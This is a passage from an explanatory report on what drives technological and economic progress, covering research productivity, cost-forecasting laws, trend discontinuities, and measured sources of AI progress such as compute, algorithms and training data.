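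These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group (where one of Fort's co-authors works), argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious way to restore fast growth is to add more and better researchers, which AI could supply. If the constraint lies between the idea and its use, many automated researchers would produce many more patents but much less additional growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. Current evidence can't show how much of the slowdown comes from finding ideas and how much from putting them to use.

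### Why the estimates are fragile

Even if growth does come from research in the way Jones described, it is hard to estimate how strongly growth responds to research effort. Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should, at minimum, explain progress better than an equation with λ set to zero, where research has no effect. Existing measures often fail this test.

Research can drive progress even when the two look unrelated in the data, because research effort also responds to how progress is going. A chipmaker that needs a new generation of chips every two years will spend more when the engineering gets harder, so progress stays constant while spending varies, and the two appear unrelated. In the same way, a house's fuel use can appear unrelated to its indoor temperature because the thermostat keeps the temperature level. The bias can also make research look more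 effective than it is. If a discovery makes a field more promising, companies hire researchers because they expect quick results, and a statistician may then credit the new researchers with progress that the discovery made easy. The natural experiments on research funding avoid this problem, but only for small changes.

It is also hard to decide which research belongs to a field. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because it depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add up all the relevant work. Erdil and colleagues ask whether to measure research on a chess program by counting the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group usually grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r.

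Research spending also pays for inputs other than researchers. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to growth in these other inputs. The larger that share is, the more an estimate of r based on total spending overstates the effect of additional thinking alone.

Another flaw in the count suggests that AI would have a larger effect. Ekerdt and Wu, whose work both Erdil and Fort discuss, argue that as research expands, the people who join are on average less suited to it than those already there, so output per researcher falls even if the problems get no harder. A company can run more copies of an AI system without the added copies being any worse.

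Measures of technology can be just as uncertain. One estimate from official data puts China's TFP growth at 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004. Erdil and colleagues compare this with a widely used international dataset that shows growth close to zero, mainly because it assumes China was already producing more in 1978. If Chinese research effort had grown at a hypothetical 8% a year, dividing TFP growth by research growth would give an r of 0.45 with the first estimate and about zero with the second.

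Better statistics can only partly make up for having so few observations. The equation has three unknown parameters, so solving for them takes growth rates from at least three periods, or four if growth also varies by chance. Bloom and colleagues divide the US record since 1930 into eight periods. With so little data, researchers have to rely on prior assumptions. Erdil and colleagues show that even the assumed form of the random variation can substantially change the estimates of λ, β and r. They also find that the shortcut of dividing growth rates can be misleading when λ is small. The table above suggests why, since with a λ of 0.2 technology takes many decades to respond fully to a change in research.

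### Why progress gets harder

The equation doesn't explain why β is positive. A β of 3.2 describes how quickly progress has become harder, and the constant α covers everything else that affects research, from patent law to the quality of microscopes. An economist who only wants to extend a steady trend doesn't need to know why progress has become harder. But AI would change how people do research, so its effect depends on which obstacle β represents.

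One explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first, which leaves problems that are harder for anyone, human or machine. AI would work through them faster, but each step would still take more effort than the last, so a β estimated from past data would apply to automated research too. Thorstad took this view of drug discovery. New instruments, such as the laser in Mokyr's example, are a partial exception.

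In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones offered another explanation, which he called the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. Someone who finishes training at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years for research. If training lasts until 33, only 32 years remain, and output per career falls by a fifth even if the problems are no harder. People can specialise more narrowly to save time, but they then need larger teams to combine what they know. Jones found that as knowledge grows, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams. Both trends fit his explanation well, although longer training could also reflect competition for jobs or stricter formal requirements.

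AI would largely remove this burden, because a company can train a system once and then run as many copies as it has computers for, each starting with everything the system has learned. Past estimates of β would then be too high for automated research. Nobody has measured how much of β comes from the burden of knowledge, but suppose it accounts for half of a β of 3.2, with λ at 1. Removing it would raise r from 0.31 to 0.63, and a tenfold increase in research would eventually multiply technology by about 4.2 instead of 2.05.

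Martin Weitzman's 1998 model builds on the observation that most new ideas combine old ones. Edison, for example, combined his electric lamp with the way gas companies distributed fuel to homes. A hundred ideas form 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand form 499,500, so researchers never run out of combinations, but they have limited time to test them. If each researcher can test and develop a fixed number a year, the flow of new ideas depends only on research effort, not on the existing stock, so β in the equation is 1 when A counts ideas. A fixed number of researchers then adds the same number of ideas every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock.

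If this is the main limit, AI's effect depends on how researchers test a combination. An AI system can check millions of combinations of mathematical results by reasoning alone. For new alloys or drugs, it can rank the candidates and discard the worst, but someone still has to make and test the best ones. Progress would speed up until laboratories became the limit, and after that it would depend on how much the rankings improved.

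Firms might also use AI to search for the wrong kinds of invention. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) combines the recombination view with Aghion and Howitt's model of competition. In the combined model, AI makes it easier to connect distant fields, which leads to more radical inventions. But it also helps competitors, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time and risky projects become less attractive. Under some conditions, firms first use AI to attempt more radical combinations, then switch to small improvements as they automate more of the work. Growth can still rise, because the small improvements come more often.

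The early evidence on where AI directs research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, in which natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the tools probably don't explain the whole difference in output. But after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure nobody had known.

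All three obstacles probably slow research today, in proportions that differ between fields. Each can produce decades in which research effort rises and growth does not, so we can't use figures for the whole economy to separate their effects. Forecasters who apply a past value of r to automated research assume that AI would face the same mix of obstacles as people. They will underestimate AI's effect on progress if the burden of knowledge is a large part of the mix, and overestimate it if most of the delay comes from physical tests and past research benefited from a growing supply of laboratories.

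## Can progress be forecast from trends alone?

A forecaster could try to avoid these disputes about causes by extending past trends. Research on computer chips became much less productive between 1971 and 2014, but anyone who assumed that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling about every two years would have been roughly right throughout. They wouldn't have needed to know why the research was getting harder or how many engineers it took. If many trends are this reliable, a forecast of AI progress might not need a theory either.

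### Two laws of falling costs

Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, made the prediction about transistors. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.

An older rule relates cost to the number of units produced rather than to time. In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time a factory doubled the total number it had ever made. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing.

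Suppose a product costs $100 a unit after its makers have produced 1,000 units, and each doubling of that total cuts the cost by 20%. The cost is then $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000. If the total doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 7% a year. Someone with only a list of costs and dates would conclude that the product followed Moore's law.

### How well the formulas forecast

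*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, from chemicals and computer hardware to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past date and comparing the forecast with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The choice of formula mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

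Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and τ is the number of years ahead, the average squared error is

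K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from a slight error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The τ²/m term becomes the larger of the two once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 10% and twenty years of past changes.

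| Years ahead | Forecast cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1.6 of today's | a factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | 1/2.7 of today's | a factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | 1/7.4 of today's | a factor of 2.0 |

Even after twenty years, the expected improvement is much larger than the typical error. Farmer and Lafond tested this approach on 53 technologies. Once they allowed for shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, the errors grew with the horizon much as their theory predicted. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of work on such models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

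These results seriously challenge the view that forecasting requires a causal theory. The trends were informative even though factories burned down, firms went bankrupt and governments changed policies during the years covered by the data. Some technologies broke from their old trends, but Farmer and Lafond counted the resulting errors and found that such breaks were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. People who knew the details of a technology often made worse forecasts. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

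The record of trend forecasting is a little less impressive than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They could identify those 13 because they had the full history of each technology. A forecaster at the start of the nuclear industry would not have known that its costs were about to rise. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has shown no long-term trend for 150 years, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000 between 1956 and 2013. Trends show this difference but don't explain it, so they are little help in forecasting a technology too new to have one.

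### Why both laws fit

Wright's law and Moore's law imply different drivers of progress, yet they forecast almost equally well. Nagy and colleagues confirmed an explanation that Devendra Sahal proposed in 1979. In almost every technology they studied, cumulative production grew roughly exponentially. If production grows exponentially at a rate g and cost falls exponentially at a rate μ, then cost also falls as a power of production, with exponent μ/g, so either law implies the other. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found that when one law produced a large forecasting error, the other usually produced one in the same direction.

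The two laws give different forecasts only when production departs from its usual growth rate. Suppose a government buys so much of the same $100 product that cumulative production doubles every 18 months instead of every three years.

| What lowers the cost | After 12 years of normal production | After 12 years of faster production |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | $41 | $41 |
| Time and experience equally | $41 | $26 |
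| Experience alone | $41 | $17 |

The historical record contains only the first column of prices, where the three explanations agree. The government could judge whether its purchases were worthwhile only from the second column. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish between the laws without enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database had none. One of their six formulas, which included both time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

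The same difficulty arises with research effort and economic growth, where two series have risen smoothly together for generations. This difficulty makes a good forecasting record weak evidence for a causal claim. Wright's law could slightly outperform other models in every hindcast even if extra production did nothing to lower costs.

### A test from the Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied US military production in the Second World War, which rose very quickly, levelled off and then fell as military needs changed. In peacetime, a falling price leads people to buy more, so part of the link between production and cost comes from lower costs raising production. The wartime government mostly bought what it needed regardless of price, and an official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

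Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour needed for each car kept falling. Large monthly output therefore can't have been the main reason for the savings. The total number of cars already built kept rising, so it could have been the main reason, but so could the passage of time.

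To separate those two, Lafond and colleagues combined many products whose production rose and fell at different times. They used three datasets. The yearly and per-doubling falls below are calculated from their estimates.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Fall per year from time alone | Share of the decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 23% | 33% |
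| Cost per unit, 523 military products | 4% | 5% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 5% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps this conclusion. If so, the middle row of the earlier table is roughly right for the $100 product. Buying more of a product makes it cheaper, but by less than a forecaster would expect from the experience curve alone.

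The evidence is strongest for labour and weakest for contract prices, where the effect of experience was not statistically significant once time was included. That effect disappeared when each branch had its own time trend, though the estimate was very imprecise. Individual products also differed widely from the average. And wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas the designs of modern solar panels and chips keep changing.

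For forecasts about automated research, the bigger problem is that "experience" and "time" may include the effects of other causes. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product. If engineers did more research on the products that factories were making in large numbers, some of the effect of that research would appear as experience, while the effect of any ideas that spread from other industries would appear as time. Passing months don't lower costs by themselves, so "time" is a residual, much like total factor productivity. Even this unusually good natural experiment therefore leaves between a third and 60% of the decline without an identified cause, and it can't show what ten times as much research would have done.

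### How often do trends jump?

Trend forecasts would also fail if technologies often jumped far ahead of their past trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on the research group AI Impacts' search for such jumps in 37 technological trends. The group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and an invention suddenly added 150, that would be a jump of 150 years. Grace called a jump large if it was more than 100 years, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

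Ten events met both conditions, and nuclear weapons had the most extreme effect. Weight for weight, chemical explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power over about a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times its power. Another five events caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years of progress, and 48 more caused departures that meant little because the trends were too noisy or short.

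Large, clear jumps were rare in the trends AI Impacts (2015) studied, at about one for every thousand years of trend, though about a third of the trends had at least one. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

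The size of a jump depends on which curve the forecaster fits to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the growth rate of warships had been rising, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for this. That curve predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern* on many measures. Forecasts that fit a similar curve to AI or economic output could also fail in this way.

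Some jumps came from steady progress that the chosen measure did not capture. Aeroplanes improved year by year after 1903, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way without stopping. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 351 years. A forecaster could have predicted this by tracking the range of aeroplanes, but not from ocean crossings alone. Automated research might have a similar threshold if AI systems that can do most of a project save little time until they can do all of it.

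A theory would not always have improved forecasts. Physicists had an excellent theory of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, and they thought it ruled out superconductivity much above 30 degrees over absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted at more than 90 degrees over absolute zero.

Changes in the rate of progress were more common than isolated jumps. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, the main risk for a trend forecaster is that progress shifts to a new rate and stays there.

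AI Impacts examined only two AI trends and found no substantial jumps in either. Chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading approach to image recognition, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, although that trend was based on just two years of data.

### AI's own trends

Forecasters now rely mainly on two broader measures of AI progress. The first comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, but it isn't limited to working for an hour.

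The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many tests into one score by jointly estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is, which allows comparisons between models that were given different tests. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 80.

Both measures show faster progress since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at just over four months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires 80% success. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that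 the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The leading score has since risen at roughly the same pace, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of starting date. Claude Opus 4.5 was about five doublings short of a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. A model would reach that horizon in early 2027 at the doubling time since 2024, but not until the middle of 2028 at the doubling time since 2019. Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that, if AI progress behaves like the technologies they studied, error in the estimated trend becomes the main source of uncertainty once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. For a trend that began in 2024, that happens within a few years.

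METR is also running out of suitable tasks. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In March it had found a flaw in its method, and correcting it lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An error of that size shifts the dates above by only a month or two. But without reliable measurements above 16 hours, nobody can use this measure to tell whether progress in the rest of 2026 sped up, slowed down or stayed on trend.

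### What happens when the inputs change

A steady trend can result from large changes that offset each other. In chips, for example, hiring made up for falling research productivity. Nobody could have predicted from transistor counts alone what would have happened if that hiring had stopped.

AI's trends have the same weakness, since spending on computing power has grown exponentially along with the time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen if growth in spending slowed. In their model, a longer horizon comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms, which in turn come from computing power spent on experiments. Since computing power and the horizon have both grown at constant rates, the model implies that the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power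 would also halve that of the horizon.

They then applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows after about 2028. A one-month horizon would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the extended trend suggests. If 80% success is required, the delay would be seven years. The exact dates are already doubtful because they are based on the slower trend from 2019 to 2025, but the delay shows how much a forecast can depend on an input that the trend line leaves out.

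Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of openly available AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. The horizon rose with computing power in about the way the model requires, across roughly four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They do not consider this result decisive, and it tests only the effect of training larger models, not their assumption that experiments are what limits progress in algorithms.

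That assumption matters most for automated research. It rules out any acceleration from AI researchers alone, because extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra computing power. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which human researchers contribute to better algorithms. If the number of researchers and computing power grow at similar rates, both versions lead to the same relationship. The past trend then can't distinguish between them, for the same reason that peacetime prices can't distinguish Wright's law from Moore's.

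Suppose the horizon has been doubling every seven months, and then growth in computing power halves while automation triples the growth of research labour. If all past progress came from computing power, the horizon will double every 14 months. If half came from computing power and half from research labour, it will double every four months. Both forecasts start from the same trend, and to choose between them a forecaster needs to know how much each input contributed to past progress in AI.

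## What has caused progress in AI itself?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs to AI progress: computing power (compute), algorithms (the methods for designing and training a model), and data (the text and other examples a model learns from). All three have improved together, and researchers can measure some much better than others.

### How well researchers can measure each input

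Compute is the easiest to measure because it has a natural unit, the arithmetic operation. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Many of the underlying figures are outsiders' estimates, because companies often keep the actual numbers secret. The public knows least about post-training, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as reasoning through a problem before it answers.

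Researchers can measure the quantity of data in tokens, but they have no standard unit for its quality. A page of solved maths problems may contain as many tokens as a page of advertising, but there is no standard way to say how many pages of advertising one page of maths is worth as training data.

Algorithmic progress has no natural unit, so researchers measure it by the compute it saves. If a new model matches an older one with a third of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train but scores much lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho works out how much extra compute the older GPT models would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score, which implies that efficiency rose two- to fivefold each year.

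Algorithmic efficiency is therefore a residual, like total factor productivity. It includes every improvement that the compute figure leaves out, such as a better design, cleaner data, or practice on questions that resemble the test. It can even include compute that other people used to train an earlier model. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. This counts as a gain of more than thirtyfold only because the calculation ignores the compute used to train BERT.

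### From 3 times a year to 60

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It started with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of training data, and assumed that each parameter and each token became more effective at a constant rate. On the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, which most writers round to three.

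Since compute also grew steadily over those years, it is hard to separate its effect from the effect of time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by using families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

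C = k·log F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is everything else. They estimated k within each family. Once k is known, b is whatever remains of a model's score, and if b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

They had enough data for three families, all made by Meta, and the answer depends heavily on which one they used.

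| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain in efficiency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

If compute helps less, algorithms must account for more of the same overall improvement. Matching each unit of that algorithmic gain by scaling alone would also have taken more compute, so the estimate of algorithmic progress rises for both reasons. The average k gives an estimate of about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

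The highest estimates measure something different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks how quickly the least compute used to train a model at each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. But individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, according to the results table in the full version. Without the 30,000-fold level, the weighted average falls to about 25-fold.

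These figures describe how fast other developers catch up with a capability that already exists. They can do so cheaply by training on a leading model's answers, but that doesn't mean the next leading model will arrive any sooner. For a forecast of automated research, the more relevant quantity is how much the best possible model would improve if compute stayed fixed. Nobody can observe this directly, because it would require knowing how well 2012 methods would have worked with 2023 compute.

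The later estimates also include some gains from post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, and they use benchmark scores, which developers can raise by preparing models for the tests. Ho thinks that all the evidence is poor but that several different methods would be unlikely to agree on rapid progress by coincidence. His own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) favours the lower end, because it finds that training efficiency and the efficiency of running finished models rise at about the same rate once hardware improvements are taken out. But the evidence on running models covers only two benchmarks and a few openly available models.

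This uncertainty is large enough to change which input appears to have mattered most. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year and progress depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. Compute then accounts for 59% of the growth on a logarithmic scale if efficiency grew threefold a year, but only 41% if efficiency grew tenfold.

A single rate for the whole industry also hides large differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Over the period studied, frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while the algorithmic improvements that developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the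 result in either direction, and that true progress may have been as much as nine times slower.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but Ho points out that the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible for the gains in efficiency. They started from the total gain of about 22,000-fold that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

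One study trained a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, then replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient when measured.

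They next trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with scale. The modern Transformer's advantage over one built from older components stayed almost constant as scale increased.

Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the benefit of Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. This gain also grows with compute. The table shows their extrapolation of these results to the compute of notable models in 2023. The doublings are calculated from their figures.

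| Source of the gain | Size at 2023 scale | Doublings | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | Yes |
| Other innovations they counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | Hardly |
| Unexplained | 6.5× | 2.7 | Unknown |
| Total to explain | 22,000× | 14.4 | |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain that could be explained, measured in doublings. If this estimate is right, most measured algorithmic progress came from using a few inventions with more and more compute, not from a steady flow of inventions.

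The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm researchers choose for the comparison. Suppose a company adopted the Transformer in 2017, never changed it, and quadrupled its compute every year. Its algorithms would seem to improve each year compared with an LSTM, because an LSTM would fall further behind at each new scale, but they would show no improvement over the company's own previous model. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in which efficiency grows 63% a year against an LSTM and 0% against an ordinary Transformer.

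The main result's weak point is its assumption that a pattern holds for five orders of magnitude beyond what was tested. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 models used about 10^22. Even if the measured difference in scaling between the networks is off by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still account for most of the explained gain. But few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have narrowed the gap. The finding that small improvements add little at small scale is much more secure, because they measured it directly.

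### Did algorithms need compute, or did researchers design for it?

These results fit two causal accounts. One is that the gains from better algorithms depend on growing compute. If chip supplies stopped growing, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too, and most measured algorithmic progress would end. Compute may also limit discovery, because an idea that helps only large models shows little benefit in a small experiment. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test.

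The other account is that researchers looked for algorithms that would suit growing compute. Compute budgets for notable models were rising about fourfold a year, so researchers had little reason to spend their careers improving small models that would soon be obsolete. In the same way, Allen's inventors looked for ways to save labour because labour was expensive. If compute had stayed fixed, researchers would have looked for other improvements, and we can't tell from this history how many they would have found.

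There is good evidence that researchers did work on problems that growth in compute had created. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that much research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a 2019 method called multi-query attention, which greatly reduced the memory a model needs to handle long documents but performed slightly worse than the original Transformer on short ones. An efficiency estimate based on short documents would show this useful invention as a loss of efficiency.

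Ho suspects that large improvements at fixed compute are hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already. This argument is weaker if they had little reason to look. He also gives some evidence against the strongest version of the view that algorithmic progress requires growing compute. In the year before he wrote, AI capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates questions about past progress, which are easier to answer, from the most important question, which is whether algorithms could improve quickly while total compute stayed constant. Most of these studies cover periods when compute was growing, so they provide little direct evidence on that question.

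### How much of it was data?

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the word "algorithmic" is misleading because most of this progress comes from training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 even though their design and training setup are almost identical. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to the data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge numbers of maths problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions of the kind that appear in benchmarks. He compares Llama 2 to a child who has never been to school, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have prepared them for a single exam since birth.

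Millidge also points out that AI companies spend heavily on data labelling, and that two labelling firms each had revenue of about $1 billion. He admits that his argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence. He proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design and a public collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. At their largest scale, 10^19 operations, the newest data was 12 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest design was 3.7 times as efficient. Efficiency therefore doubled about 3.6 times from data and 1.9 times from design.

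Patel and Han also report that efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year when they changed design and data together, or about 15-fold over six years. The two separate gains would multiply to about 44-fold if they were independent, so they seem to overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. There is no unique way to divide that overlap between the two causes.

The result supports Millidge for small models, but it may not hold for the largest ones. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text. A large one may do better with more text, even if the average quality is lower. Patel and Han also tested only public data, not the text that companies now generate with AI or buy from experts. Most of their collections were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and improving the selection will eventually stop helping.

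This seems to contradict the finding that the Transformer was the main source of progress, partly because the two studies cover different periods. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their study excludes the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also measured performance with test questions, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text. Training on text chosen to resemble an exam improves exam scores much more than it improves the prediction of a random web page. An economist who estimates the share of progress due to data therefore has to specify the years, the scale and the test.

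### Has AI become a cause of its own progress?

AI systems now help write the software that AI companies use in research. To judge how much this speeds up AI progress, we need to distinguish between how much code AI writes, how much time it saves, and how much more research gets done as a result.

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. If each line of code is as useful and concise as it was before, uplift from coding agents is more than twofold in all his models. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

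The result depends on these assumptions. Suppose, for example, that research output has an elasticity of one third with respect to code. Eight times as much code then doubles research output, since 8^(1/3) is 2. But if AI systems write twice as many lines for the same job, useful code has grown only fourfold, and research output rises by a factor of only about 1.6. We can't infer either the elasticity or the amount of padding from Anthropic's count of merged code.

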